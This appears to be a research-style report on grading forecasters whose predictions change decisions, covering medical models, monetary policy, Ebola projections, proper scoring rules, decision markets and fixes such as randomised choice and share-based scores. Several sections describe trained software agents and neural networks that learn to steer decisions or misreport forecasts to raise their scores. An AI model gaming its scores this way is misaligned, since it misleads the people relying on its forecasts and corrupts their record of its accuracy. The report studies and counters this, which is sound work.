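Weighting advisors by headline accuracy would do real damage here. Suppose the AI listens only to A and B, follows the one with more weight, and updates the weights multiplicatively using the log score of each headline forecast. Each storm without a flood multiplies B's weight relative to A's by 4.5, and each flood multiplies A's weight relative to B's by 8. While A leads, the barrier closes and most storms raise B's relative weight. Once B leads, the barrier stays open until floods put A back in the lead. In the long run, the AI would follow A in about 54% of storms, and about 42% of all storms would cause floods instead of 10%. A slower learning rate would make the switches rarer without changing these proportions.

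Scoring by benefit puts A and C well ahead of B, but benefit is much harder to measure. It depends on what would have happened with the barrier open and on what the AI would have done without the advice. If the AI would have closed the barrier before every big storm anyway, A's warning prevented nothing. If A and C both give warnings and either would have been enough, taking away one changes nothing, so each gets a benefit of zero even though together they prevented most of the floods.

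### Accurate forecasts that do harm

Medical forecasts can change the outcomes they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) contrasts two kinds of hospital model. One flags patients who are likely to return soon after discharge, which prompts extra care. That care keeps them at home, so the forecast looks mistaken. The other predicts death, which can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as forecast.

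van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work through a hypothetical case of the harmful kind. A medical center wants to give fewer patients with end-stage cancer palliative radiotherapy, because of its side effects. It decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. These are the patients with slow-growing tumors, but fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center withdraws the treatment from exactly the people it helps.

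In an invented example, half of the patients have slow-growing tumors, and 70% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumors, and 50% of them survive six months with radiotherapy and 30% without it. The center used to treat everyone, so the model learned to forecast a survival probability of 0.7 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. When the center stops treating patients with forecasts below 0.6, average survival falls from 60% to 50%.

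The model's record gets better. Medical researchers usually use AUC to measure how well a model separates survivors from patients who die. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because outcomes for the two tumor types are now further apart. The expected Brier penalty stays at 0.23, since a forecast of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25 whether the patient lives or dies. The model is now badly calibrated for fast-growing tumors, but the center can fix that by retraining it on the new records. The forecast for those patients then drops to 0.3, and the expected penalty falls to 0.21, its lowest level so far.

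In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful models sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUC after deployment, even without extreme treatment effects. A helpful model's AUC can also fall, because when doctors give an effective treatment to the patients at highest risk, those patients' outcomes move closer to everyone else's. A hospital that dropped the model for losing accuracy would lose a tool that helped its patients.

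A change in AUC therefore means little unless the grader knows what doctors did before. When a hospital starts to treat only patients with a good prognosis, a rise in AUC indicates harm if it previously treated everyone and benefit if it previously treated no one. Calibration is no more reliable. The same paper proves that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, they either have not changed how they treat patients or have changed treatment only where it makes no difference. The proofs cover a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that used to treat all patients alike, so real cases will be less clear-cut. Despite these results, guidance from American and European drug regulators centers on monitoring predictive performance.

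Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer to test a model by giving it to some caregivers at random, withholding it from others, and comparing how their patients fare. This measures benefit directly, but only for the model in the trial. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) finds that using such a trial to learn about an untested model requires further assumptions. One is that decision-makers trust a better-performing model more, and that this added trust improves outcomes when the model's prediction is correct and worsens them when it is wrong. A decision-maker who ran an experiment on A's advice would need similar assumptions to learn anything about B's.

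A low credit rating can hurt a firm by raising the interest it pays, which makes default more likely. Suppose a firm would have a 2% chance of default with a high rating and a 10% chance with a low one, and each rating stands for exactly that risk. Either rating would be accurate, but the low one would make default five times as likely. *Feedback effects of credit ratings* (Manso, 2013) concludes that agencies should consider the borrower's chance of survival as well as accuracy. In the paper's model, even an agency that always rates accurately may cut a rating several notches at once after a small piece of bad news.

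An inaccurate rating may do more good than an accurate one. In *Credit ratings and investments*, Bayona, Peia and Vlahu compared laboratory markets with and without a rating agency and found that inflated ratings improved market outcomes by helping investors coordinate. A grading rule that rewarded helpful exaggeration would be risky, though, because it would give rating agencies an excuse to favor borrowers, which critics already accuse them of doing.

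### Why a well-used indicator stops predicting

Central banks always face the flood barrier problem, because they act on inflation forecasts in order to change inflation. In *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy*, Woodford (1994) asks whether forecasting regressions, which measure how well an indicator predicted inflation in past data, can show whether the indicator is useful to a central bank. This is difficult because past inflation depends partly on how the bank responded to the indicator.

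Suppose that without a response from the bank, inflation would miss its target by s + e percentage points. The indicator reveals s in advance, but nobody can foresee e. Let s and e be independent, with standard deviations of 2 points and 1 point. If the bank ignores the indicator, s explains 80% of the variance in inflation. If the bank adjusts interest rates to offset half of s, that share falls to 50%. If it offsets all of s, inflation is as stable as the bank can make it, but the indicator explains none of the remaining variance, so a statistician looking at this case would conclude that the indicator is worthless.

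Suppose an economist reads the indicator and warns each year that inflation will miss the target by s. The bank hits its target because it listens, and the economist's forecasts end up with a mean squared error of 5. A colleague who ignores the data and always forecasts that inflation will be on target has a better record, with a mean squared error of 1.

Instead of judging indicators itself, a bank might adjust interest rates until private forecasters expect inflation to be exactly on target. But forecasters who understand this policy will always forecast the target, so their forecasts no longer help the bank decide whether to raise or lower rates. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, show that such a policy is typically inconsistent with any equilibrium in which people form their expectations rationally. They accept that private forecasts may contain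 useful information, but conclude that the bank must ultimately rely on an explicit structural model of the economy. In this report's terms, the bank needs to know what inflation would be under each interest rate, which it can't learn from a record of headline accuracy.

Forecasters who earned their records before anyone acted on their forecasts may also fall in the rankings once people do. *Algometrics* (Schmitt, 2026) gives a financial example in which a market return equals a visible signal plus noise. A bold forecaster predicts the full signal, and a cautious one predicts a quarter of it. While nobody trades on the forecasts, their mean squared errors are 0.25 and 0.81, respectively. Investors who trade on a forecast push the return in the opposite direction, by an amount that grows with the size of the forecast and the number of investors who adopt it. At an adoption level of 1, the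 errors become 2.07 for the bold forecaster and 0.42 for the cautious one. The ranking reverses at an adoption level of about 0.44.

Schmitt also proves that no amount of data from the earlier period is enough to predict this, because those data are consistent with any strength of market reaction. Randomly varying the trades can reveal it. A decision-maker who picks advisors by their record from a time when nobody acted on their advice, and then starts following it, is therefore relying on scores from a different situation.

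### Grading scenarios by their assumptions

Researchers seldom evaluate epidemic forecasts during or after an outbreak, as Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2019) note in *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub is an exception, and its evaluators made an unusually serious attempt to measure conditional accuracy. In each round, four to nine teams projected cases, hospitalizations and deaths three months to a year ahead, usually under four scenarios that differed in factors such as vaccine uptake and the spread of new variants.

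*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) checked how closely each scenario's assumptions matched events before grading the projections. A projection that assumes 80% vaccine coverage should not lose marks for missing the case count in a country that reached 60%. New variants that the scenarios had not anticipated took over after 22 weeks on average, and only 31% of scenario-weeks had assumptions close enough to reality to count as plausible. In those weeks, the 95% intervals of the teams' combined projection contained the actual number of cases 79% of the time, compared with a median of 40% for individual teams.

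The method gives graders some discretion, because they decide afterwards which scenarios were closest to reality. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that this may favor the projections over ordinary forecasts, which get only one attempt. They also found that the plausible scenario-weeks had the best scores in only 24 of 42 comparisons, which suggests the combined projection was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. They lacked the data to judge the assumptions about social distancing and similar measures, the part of the scenarios officials controlled most directly.

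None of these grades measures benefit, as the evaluators point out. An official deciding whether to recommend a booster needs to know the difference between the scenarios with and without it. Suppose a team projects 100,000 hospitalizations without boosters and 80,000 with them, officials recommend boosters, and 60,000 people go to hospital. The projection was a third too high, but boosters may still have prevented 20,000 hospitalizations. Another team could project exactly 60,000 while wrongly believing that boosters make no difference, the same mistake B made about the barrier. In two rounds in 2021, the Hub got the timing and size of the Delta wave wrong, and its projections scored worse than in any other period, but it still warned that a resurgence was likely.

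### The Ebola projection

In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a well-known warning about the Ebola epidemic in West Africa that later looked wrong. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues) projected about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by January 20, 2015, or 1.4 million after a correction for unreported cases. The epidemic ended with 28,610 cases, including those in Guinea, according to *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017). Even the uncorrected projection was nearly 20 times that total.

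The 1.4 million figure made the headlines, but the CDC's forecast was conditional. The large figures assumed no additional interventions and no change in people's behavior. In the same report, the CDC projected that the epidemic would be almost over by January 20 if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or otherwise isolated by late December. It also said the higher figures would become very unlikely if governments quickly carried out the measures they had planned.

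Neil Ferguson, who worked on the World Health Organization's response, told The Economist in *Predictions with a purpose* that one aim of such projections was "to wake up the world". CDC staff write in *Ebola in West Africa* that the model was key to speeding up and expanding the response. Chowell and colleagues criticize the early models but also think the dire estimates were probably a catalyst for the response. If so, the projection may have done more good than an accurate one would have. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) make the general point in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that the Ebola forecast that minimizes deaths may not be the most accurate one.

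Grading advisors on benefit alone would encourage them to exaggerate, and people trust advisors less after they exaggerate. In October 2014, after new Ebola cases had leveled off at about 1,000 a week, WHO officials warned that there could be 10,000 a week in two months. The Economist concluded that it would be harder to get the world's attention next time.

### When "my warning worked" is a testable defense

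When the CDC revised its estimates in January 2015, its *Questions and Answers* (2015) explained that the earlier ones had described what could happen if nobody acted, and that many people had since done so. This may well be true, but anyone whose prediction of disaster fails can claim the same.

Suppose B was right about the flood barrier, so the risk of a flood is 10% per storm whether the barrier is open or closed. The AI believes A, closes the barrier and sees floods in 10% of storms, and A takes credit for the storms without floods. The record is the same as it would be if A's warning were true. Leaving the barrier open could help show who is right, since three storms in a row without a flood are about 91 times as likely if B is right than if A is. But if A is right, those three storms would bring 2.4 floods on average.

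A decision-maker who can't afford the experiment can still make the excuse harder to abuse, by accepting it only from advisors who committed themselves beforehand. The following should be on record before anyone acts:

1. The action that would avert the harm, defined so that other people can check whether it happened. "A stronger response" is too vague, while "70% of patients in isolation by December 22" is not.
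2. A forecast with the action and another without it, each with a date and a range. An advisor who describes only the disaster has made no prediction about a world that responds.
3. What should happen before the action takes effect, and how outcomes should differ between places that act early and late. These forecasts can fail even if everyone eventually acts.
4. What the decision-maker plans to do anyway. The decision-maker has to supply this, ideally before hearing the advice, because otherwise nobody can separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the action.

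The CDC specified the 70% threshold and estimated that each month's delay would roughly triple the number of daily cases at the peak. It also compared its projections with cases reported about two weeks after the model's data ended, and they were within 9% in both countries. Experts could therefore criticize the projection before the outcome was known. In *Expert reaction to Centers for Disease Control (CDC) estimate*, a collection of comments by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, Adam Kucharski said it was nearly impossible to forecast accurately beyond the next month or so.

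The defense explains only part of the forecast's error in Liberia. The Ebola model had projected about 23,000 reported cases there by October 31, 2014, without further action, and the actual number was 6,525. In *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, Washington and Meltzer (2015) used the same model to estimate that isolating patients and burying the dead safely had prevented about 9,100 cases. That leaves more than 7,000 of the 16,500 missing cases unexplained, even though the model's makers had every reason to want it vindicated. Washington and Meltzer also estimated that only 55% of patients were in treatment units or safer community settings during the period they studied, when cases were already falling.

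Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the forecast for inaction. The CDC's model assumed that cases would keep growing exponentially, but Chowell and colleagues show that growth in individual districts was slower than exponential from early on. This was true even in Guéckédou, the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, before any large-scale intervention. The finding doesn't fully refute the CDC's projection, because the projection explicitly assumed that behavior would not change, and part of the slowdown may have come from frightened people avoiding the sick. But a forecast that holds only if people ignore an epidemic around them is of limited use for planning.

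It is even harder to establish whether the warning prompted the response. The US government and international organizations had recently announced commitments to support the control measures, according to the CDC's report, so some of the response was under way before the projection appeared, though officials may have seen the figures in advance. Without a record of what officials intended to do before they saw the figures, nobody can determine how many of the 9,100 prevented cases to credit to the forecast.

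## Why advisors scored on accuracy steer decisions

A separate forecast for each action can stay true whatever the decision-maker does. But the forecasts still determine which action the decision-maker takes, and so which forecast the grader can check. Suppose a clinic can treat a patient with surgery or a drug. An advisor reports the chance of recovery under each, the clinic picks the treatment with the higher reported chance, and the grader scores only that treatment's forecast. The report doesn't affect the true chances. The advisor wants a good score and has no preference between the treatments.

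In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm found that such an advisor may score better by lying. Their example, which *Joint Scoring Rules* retells, has two actions whose true chances of success are 0.5 and 0.25. Here the actions are surgery and the drug, and success means recovery. The log score in the table is one plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability the advisor gave to what happened, so higher is better.

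| Report for surgery | Report for the drug | Clinic's choice | Expected log score | Expected Brier penalty | Patient's chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (true) | 0.25 (true) | Surgery | 0.699 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 (false) | 0.25 (true) | Drug | 0.756 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

The lie halves the patient's chance of recovery and improves the advisor's score on both measures. Nobody can detect it from the record, because the clinic never performs the surgery and the forecast for the drug is accurate. If a hospital chain used multiplicative updating to weight advisors at separate clinics, the liar would typically have about 14 times the honest advisor's weight after each had advised on 20 patients.

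### Predictable failure scores better than uncertain success

An honest forecaster's expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This penalty is largest when p is one half, so the forecaster scores best when people choose actions that are nearly certain to succeed or nearly certain to fail. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who finds traffic on one highway hard to predict. By announcing a terrible jam there, the forecaster can send every driver to a road that is easier to predict and never be penalized for the false alarm.

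With two actions, steering improves an advisor's score only when the two chances of success add up to less than 1. The chances for surgery and the drug add up to 0.75, so they meet this condition. If the chances were 0.9 and 0.6, the better treatment would also be the more predictable one, and honesty would earn the best score. The same condition holds for the log score and for other strictly proper scores that treat success and failure alike. Advisors are therefore most tempted to mislead when all the options are poor, as with a late-stage cancer or a failing company.

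The flood barrier is a safe case because the chances of staying dry, 0.9 with the barrier closed and 0.2 with it open, add up to 1.1. If an open barrier instead made a flood 98% likely, the sum would fall below 1, to 0.92. An advisor could then cut its expected penalty from 0.09 to 0.02 by claiming that closing the barrier raised the risk of a flood to 0.99. The AI would leave the barrier open, and 98 storms in 100 would cause floods instead of 10.

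### Two limits on scoring rules

Othman and Sandholm first show that no deterministic decision rule can make honesty about every action strictly better than any other report. For example, two patients might each have a 0.5 chance of success with surgery, while the drug would give the first a 0.25 chance and the second a 0.2 chance. The honest report for either patient leads to surgery, and so would the other patient's report. Since surgery is equally likely to succeed for both, whichever report has the higher expected score for one patient also has it for the other. Honest reporting therefore cannot be strictly better for both. Every deterministic rule allows pairs of cases like this, so the most a designer can hope for is that advisors gain nothing by lying about rejected actions.

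The weaker goal is that the decision-maker takes the best action, the advisor reports honestly on it, and the advisor gains nothing by lying about the others. The second result is that even this is impossible if the decision-maker takes the action with the highest report and the score is symmetric, meaning that relabeling the actions or swapping success with failure doesn't change it.

The proof uses G(p), an honest advisor's expected score when the chosen action has probability p of working. G must be strictly convex for honesty about the chosen action to be strictly best. Symmetry also requires G(p) to equal G(1 − p), so G is lowest at one half. The advisor therefore expects a higher score from a drug that works a quarter of the time than from surgery that works half the time, and can get the clinic to choose the drug by understating surgery's chance of success.

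Symmetric scores are attractive because they measure only accuracy. A designer who uses one doesn't have to specify how much better one outcome is than another, which *Joint Scoring Rules* describes as a famously difficult part of AI alignment. A score that gives more points for success can fall outside the scope of the proof, but the designer then has to specify how much better success is.

### Markets that pay for corrections

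A decision-maker can also pool many advisors' forecasts in a prediction market. In the version discussed here, advisors take turns replacing the current public forecast with their own. After the event, each receives their own score minus the previous advisor's. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed running one such market for each possible action and cancelling the markets for the actions not taken.

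Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show why cancelling those markets doesn't keep experts honest. In their example, a company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever the final forecast rates as more likely to make a profit. The market currently gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. Under the quadratic score, an expert who moves a forecast from r to their own belief p expects to earn 2(r − p)².

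If the expert honestly lowers the solar forecast to 1/3, the company chooses wind. The expert didn't change the wind forecast, so the reward is zero. But if the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and cancels the wind market, and the expert expects to earn 2(2/3 − 1/3)² = 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. The company's chance of a profit falls from 2/5 to 1/3.

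The expert tells this lie because they want the company to choose the action that the market was most wrong about. Someone who knows that an investment is overrated therefore has a reason to let it go ahead and collect the reward for having said so. The outcome's predictability doesn't affect this incentive, because the expert's predecessor is scored on the same outcome and subtracting one score from the other cancels its effect.

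Claiming that wind is hopeless is risky if someone else can still trade. A successor who restores wind to 2/5 makes the company choose wind and expects to earn 0.32, and the liar loses that amount. A subtler lie is to leave wind alone and lower solar to just above 2/5. The company still chooses solar, and the expert still expects to earn about 0.21. A successor with the same beliefs gains nothing by lowering solar to 1/3, because the company would switch to wind, where the forecast is already right. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) report in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* that Othman and Sandholm had described a lie of this kind.

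### No score is safe under every decision rule

The dishonest advisor at the clinic told the truth about the drug, but under other decision rules an advisor may gain by misreporting even the action that the decision-maker takes. Suppose a fund backs a long shot whenever its reported chance of success is at least 0.2, because the payoff would be huge, and otherwise backs an ordinary firm with a 0.5 chance. The long shot's true chance is 0.1. If the advisor reports this honestly, the fund backs the ordinary firm and the advisor gets a Brier penalty of 0.25. If the advisor doubles the figure to 0.2, the fund backs the long shot and the advisor's expected penalty is only 0.10.

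Boeken and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They assume that the report doesn't affect the true chances under each action, which makes the grader's job easier. Their proof covers ordinary scores that use only the forecast for the chosen action and its outcome. These scores must also be able to rate a slightly false forecast of an easy case above an honest forecast of a hard one, as 0.10 beats 0.25 in the fund's case. No such score can guarantee an accurate report on the chosen action under every deterministic decision rule, or under every rule that gives each action some chance.

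The theorem depends largely on requiring a score to work for every decision rule. Its proof uses a decision-maker who takes the predictable action only after hearing one particular false forecast, and few real people decide like that. A score designed for a known decision rule may still work. But the problem also arises under sensible rules, such as the fund's threshold, and a grader often doesn't know exactly how the decision-maker turns reports into actions.

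Randomizing some of the fund's choices would not by itself remove the incentive to lie. If the fund tossed a coin before each investment, and on heads picked one of the two firms at random instead of following its rule, the expected penalty would still be about 0.21 for an honest forecast and 0.14 for the lie. The score would also have to correct for how likely the fund was to choose each firm.

### Advisors with a stake in the decision

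Many advisors care what the decision-maker does. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall if the forecast chance of rain is too high. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it. Boutilier also mentions managers who misreport demand to draw research money to their own division, and hiring committee members who exaggerate the odds that a rival's favorite candidate will go elsewhere.

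The ceremony doesn't affect the weather, so this case meets McCarthy's condition that nobody can influence the event, but a proper score still fails to keep the forecaster honest. Suppose the mayor rents the hall when the reported chance of rain exceeds 0.5, and the kickback is worth as much to the forecaster as 0.04 points of Brier score. A forecaster who believes the chance is p expects to lose about (0.5 − p)² points by reporting just over 0.5, and so gains by lying whenever p is between 0.3 and 0.5.

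Raising the reward for accuracy helps in this case. If the mayor quadruples it, the advisor gains from lying only between 0.4 and 0.5, where the mayor is nearly indifferent and loses little from the wrong choice. At the clinic, however, quadrupling the reward would quadruple the gain from lying, because the reward for accuracy is the motive for lying there. Boutilier's remedy of compensating forecasters for the favors they forgo fully removes the incentive to lie only if the decision-maker knows what those favors are worth.

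Laboratory evidence is mixed on whether traders with outside motives can distort prediction markets. Deck, Lin and Porter (2013), in *Affecting policy by manipulating prediction markets*, found that determined manipulators with enough money could destroy a market's usefulness, while some earlier studies had found prices hard to distort. In the experiments in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers who suspected manipulation trusted the market less and chose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating it.

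### Whether people steer for the sake of a score

*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) reports an experiment on whether real advisors work out their expected scores and lie to improve them. The participants were online workers with no stake in the decision. The goal was for a computer to draw a black ball from one of two urns. Each urn held either 32 or 68 black balls out of 100, and the participants knew which. They traded in two markets, one per urn, and the computer cancelled the market for the urn it didn't use. The researchers excluded nearly half of the recruits for failing a test of the rules.

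When a lone trader faced a computer that always chose the urn with the higher price, the worse urn had the higher price 21.8% of the time. Lying couldn't influence the choice when the computer drew from both urns or picked one at random, and the figures were then 17.4% and 18.9%. Prices became less accurate only in rounds where a lie would pay, which suggests that some participants saw the opportunity. But the effect was small given that lying paid about five times as much as honesty on average.

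A rule that usually but not always chose the higher-priced urn did not make traders more honest, and it made the computer choose the worse urn 40.2% of the time. This is evidence against randomizing in a 15-minute task that paid about $2.50, but it is weaker evidence about professional advisors, who have years to learn what a grading system rewards.

With a second trader in the market, Teschner and colleagues found no manipulation. They conclude that the problem is not substantial in practice, but this second experiment was too small to rule out an effect as large as the 5.7-point increase in pricing error found for lone traders. In the rounds where lying could pay, choosing the higher-priced urn changed the combined pricing error by an estimated −0.6 points, with a standard error of 5.0.

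Few other experiments exist. ElKashef (2023) counted only two published before about 2023 in *An Experimental Analysis of Information Aggregation in Decision Markets*. ElKashef's own laboratory markets combined traders' private information, and how well they did so depended on whether the decision rule gave traders a reason to be honest.

### Steering without intent

An advisor can benefit from steering without lying. Someone who sincerely believes that surgery works only 20% of the time will send patients to the drug and get the same score as the liar. If this pessimist and an accurate advisor each advised 50 patients at separate clinics, the pessimist would have the better Brier score about 97% of the time. A hospital chain that promoted the advisors with the best records would fill its senior posts with people who underrate surgery, even if none of them had tried to improve their scores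 by steering.

Computer simulations suggest that selection does more than ordinary learning to produce advisors who steer decisions. Wang and Pfeiffer trained software agents to report on two urns, rewarding them for improving on an earlier forecast. Each agent saw one ball from one urn, so it could score highest if the decision-maker chose that urn. When the decision-maker always chose the urn with the higher report, most lone agents still learned to be accurate, although lying would have earned them a higher score. Some learned to give the other urn a falsely low report, but only when the ball they saw favored their own urn. After an unfavorable ball, an agent needed a much larger lie to change the decision, and smaller lies lowered its score, so agents learning in small steps didn't find the lie that worked.

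When three agents reported in turn, the first learned to exaggerate and the others learned to correct for it. The final forecasts were about as accurate as those made under a rule that encouraged honesty, but the first agent received most of the reward. A decision-maker who weighted the agents' advice by those rewards, treating them as a track record, would give the most influence to the agent that exaggerated.

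Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, compared ordinary training with selection. Their program had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero, so its best prediction for each was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became easier to predict in the next round. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this. The researchers then trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Under this selection, programs often learned to make a bad prediction now to make later ones easier, even though the scoring formula was the same. These programs changed outcomes directly rather than by steering a choice between actions, but weighting advisors by track record applies the same kind of selection.

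*Joint Scoring Rules* includes an experiment in which neural networks forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision-maker. The training procedure took into account how each forecast would change the decision. The networks became very accurate about the actions that the decision-maker took and less accurate about the rest, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. The worse a network's forecast for an action was, the more training pushed the network to steer the decision-maker away from that action, so the forecast never got corrected.

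Developers would seldom train a forecaster this way on purpose. *Joint Scoring Rules* lists ways it could still happen, including competition between companies that sell forecasts, and models that learn from historical data and then recognize that they can influence live events. None of these experiments involved a language model that forecasts real events. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists self-fulfilling forecasts among the problems that still need research. A forecaster's score may also rise without any change in the forecaster. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), an AI made predictions the same way throughout, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people adapted to them.

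Training on past events gives a model no practice at steering decisions, because those decisions have already been made. The risk of steering begins when developers score the model on forecasts that informed decisions, or keep whichever version has the best record in actual use.

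## Scoring rules that remove the incentive to steer

Advisors steer when one action would earn them a better score than another. A decision-maker can remove this motive by changing how it chooses actions or what it rewards. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this since 2010, and each makes honesty optimal under certain conditions. However, some lead to worse decisions or require information that the decision-maker may not have, and others produce scores that are less useful for judging who is competent.

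In the clinic example, surgery cures half of its patients and the drug cures a quarter. Under an ordinary Brier score, the advisor gains by putting surgery's chance of a cure at 0.2 so that the clinic uses the drug.

### Choosing at random and dividing the score

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, propose that the decision-maker give every action some chance of being taken, then divide the advisor's score by the chance of the action it took. Suppose the clinic draws lots so that 90% of patients get the treatment with the higher forecast and 10% get the other one. Let φ(a) be the probability of treatment a, and L(a) the expected penalty for the advisor's forecast about it. The advisor's total expected penalty is

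Σ φ(a) · L(a)/φ(a) = Σ L(a).

The probabilities cancel, so the advisor expects the same penalty as if the clinic had tried both treatments and scored both forecasts in full. Steering changes only φ, which is no longer in the sum, so the advisor can reduce the expected penalty only by making each forecast accurate.

| Report for surgery | Expected penalty without division | Expected penalty with division |
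|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (true) | 0.244 | 0.438 |
| 0.2 (false) | 0.203 | 0.528 |

If lots are drawn but the score isn't divided, the advisor still gains from the lie. With division, it loses 0.09, the square of its 0.3 error. Chen and colleagues compare the method to an overworked teaching assistant who grades only one question on each exam. Students will prepare equally for every question only if every question might be graded and the rarely graded ones count for more.

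The decision-maker must give every action some chance of being chosen. If two advisors disagree only about an action that will never be taken, any given report would earn both of them the same expected score, so no scoring rule can make honesty strictly best for both. The chance can be tiny, and advisors don't need to know it in advance. The decision-maker can set the probabilities after reading the forecasts, as long as advisors trust that none will be zero.

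If the AI leaves the flood barrier open in 1% of storms, it causes about seven extra floods per 1,000 storms. It also learns slowly, because only storms with an open barrier can separate A's record from B's. After 100 storms, there is a 37% chance that the barrier has never been open, leaving the two tied. The first time it is open, a flood puts A ahead by 77 points and a dry night puts B ahead by 63, although an ordinary Brier penalty never exceeds 1. A gains on average, but one dry night with the barrier open could give B the better record for years.

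The possible payments grow without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero. Chen and colleagues therefore show how to choose the probabilities to fit a budget. If the undivided payment could reach $1,000 and the budget is $50,000, every action needs a probability of at least 2%. With ten actions, the best action can then have a probability of up to 82%. With more than 50 actions, no set of probabilities fits the budget.

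The cancellation also assumes that advisors care only about their average payment. Suppose A dislikes risk just enough to report 0.795 under an ordinary score when A believes the probability is 0.8. In a standard model of constant risk aversion, dividing the score by 0.01 makes A report about 0.60, because the stakes are 100 times as large. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) studies bounded payments for such advisors, but in its model the decision-maker observes an uncertain state and takes no action that could change it.

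A promise to act at random is also hard to believe. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a project manager would have to risk hiring the slower of two developers, which they concede no real manager would do. Similarly, in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026), a decision-maker designs both the score and the rule for approving actions, and the approval rule that serves the decision-maker best destroys the incentive for honesty. An AI's promise could be more credible than a manager's, since its operators can publish the code that makes the random choice and log each probability. The log is needed because the division requires exact probabilities. If an official "usually" follows advice, the probability to divide by is unknown, and Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether an unbiased estimate is possible.

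In simulations, Wang and Pfeiffer used a 90/10 rule with divided scores, and groups of software agents that each saw one piece of evidence became as accurate as a single agent that saw all of it. The agents also earned similar rewards, unlike under the deterministic rule. The 90/10 rule still made the decision-maker choose the worse urn more often than it otherwise would have.

### Paying with a share of the result

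Othman and Sandholm found a score that works without random choice. Let p be the advisor's reported chance of success for the treatment that the clinic uses, and let y be 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. The advisor receives

2py − p².

If the true chance is q, the expected score is 2pq − p², which equals q² − (p − q)². The second term lowers the score whenever p differs from q, so the advisor does best by reporting p = q, which gives an expected score of q². Since q² rises with q, the advisor also wants the clinic to use the better treatment. An advisor who is honest about surgery scores 0.25 on average, while one who steers the clinic to the drug scores 0.0625.

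In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every score that keeps both the recommendation and the forecast honest amounts to giving or selling the advisor shares in the result. Here each share pays 1 if the patient recovers, and the price of the next share rises steadily from 0, reaching 1 when the advisor owns two shares. A sensible advisor buys until the price equals their estimate of the chance of recovery. If that estimate is 0.5, they buy one share for 0.25, and in general they buy 2p shares for a total of p². The size of the purchase reveals the forecast, and owning the shares gives the advisor a reason to recommend the best treatment. The simplest rule in the paper gives half the score of Othman and Sandholm's rule.

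Because y is always 0 or 1, the same score can also be written as

y − (p − y)²,

which is one point for a recovery minus the ordinary Brier penalty. An advisor can still lower the penalty by steering patients toward a predictable failure, but the lost recoveries cost more than this saves. The score escapes Othman and Sandholm's impossibility proof because it treats success and failure differently.

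With more than two outcomes, shares reveal less. Suppose surgery is equally likely to bring a full recovery, worth 1 to the clinic, or no recovery, worth 0. Therapy always brings a partial recovery, worth 0.49. Surgery is slightly better on average, but therapy's result is much easier to predict. If the clinic paid extra for a correct description of the possible results, the advisor might recommend therapy to collect the bonus. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a rule that never creates this temptation can strictly reward honesty only about which action is best and what its expected value is. Under such a rule, an honest advisor's expected score must depend on expected value alone. Misreporting lowers the expected score only where the curve of honest scores, G, bends, and G is flat across all distributions of outcomes with the same expected value. The advisor could therefore describe surgery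 as certain to bring a half-recovery, worth 0.5, without lowering its expected score.

Boeken and colleagues prove that a decision-maker can avoid this limit if outcomes are worth between 0 and 1 and it knows that the expected values of any two actions differ by more than some amount Δ. The clinic can then pay the advisor the value of the outcome plus a bonus, which is Δ times a strictly proper accuracy score that also runs from 0 to 1. Steering can raise the bonus by at most Δ, which is less than the advisor loses when the patient gets the worse treatment. The advisor therefore recommends the best treatment and describes all its possible results honestly. If the clinic overestimates the gap, as it would with surgery at 0.5 and therapy at 0.49, the advisor may still steer, but it will never give up more than Δ in expected value because the bonus is at most Δ.

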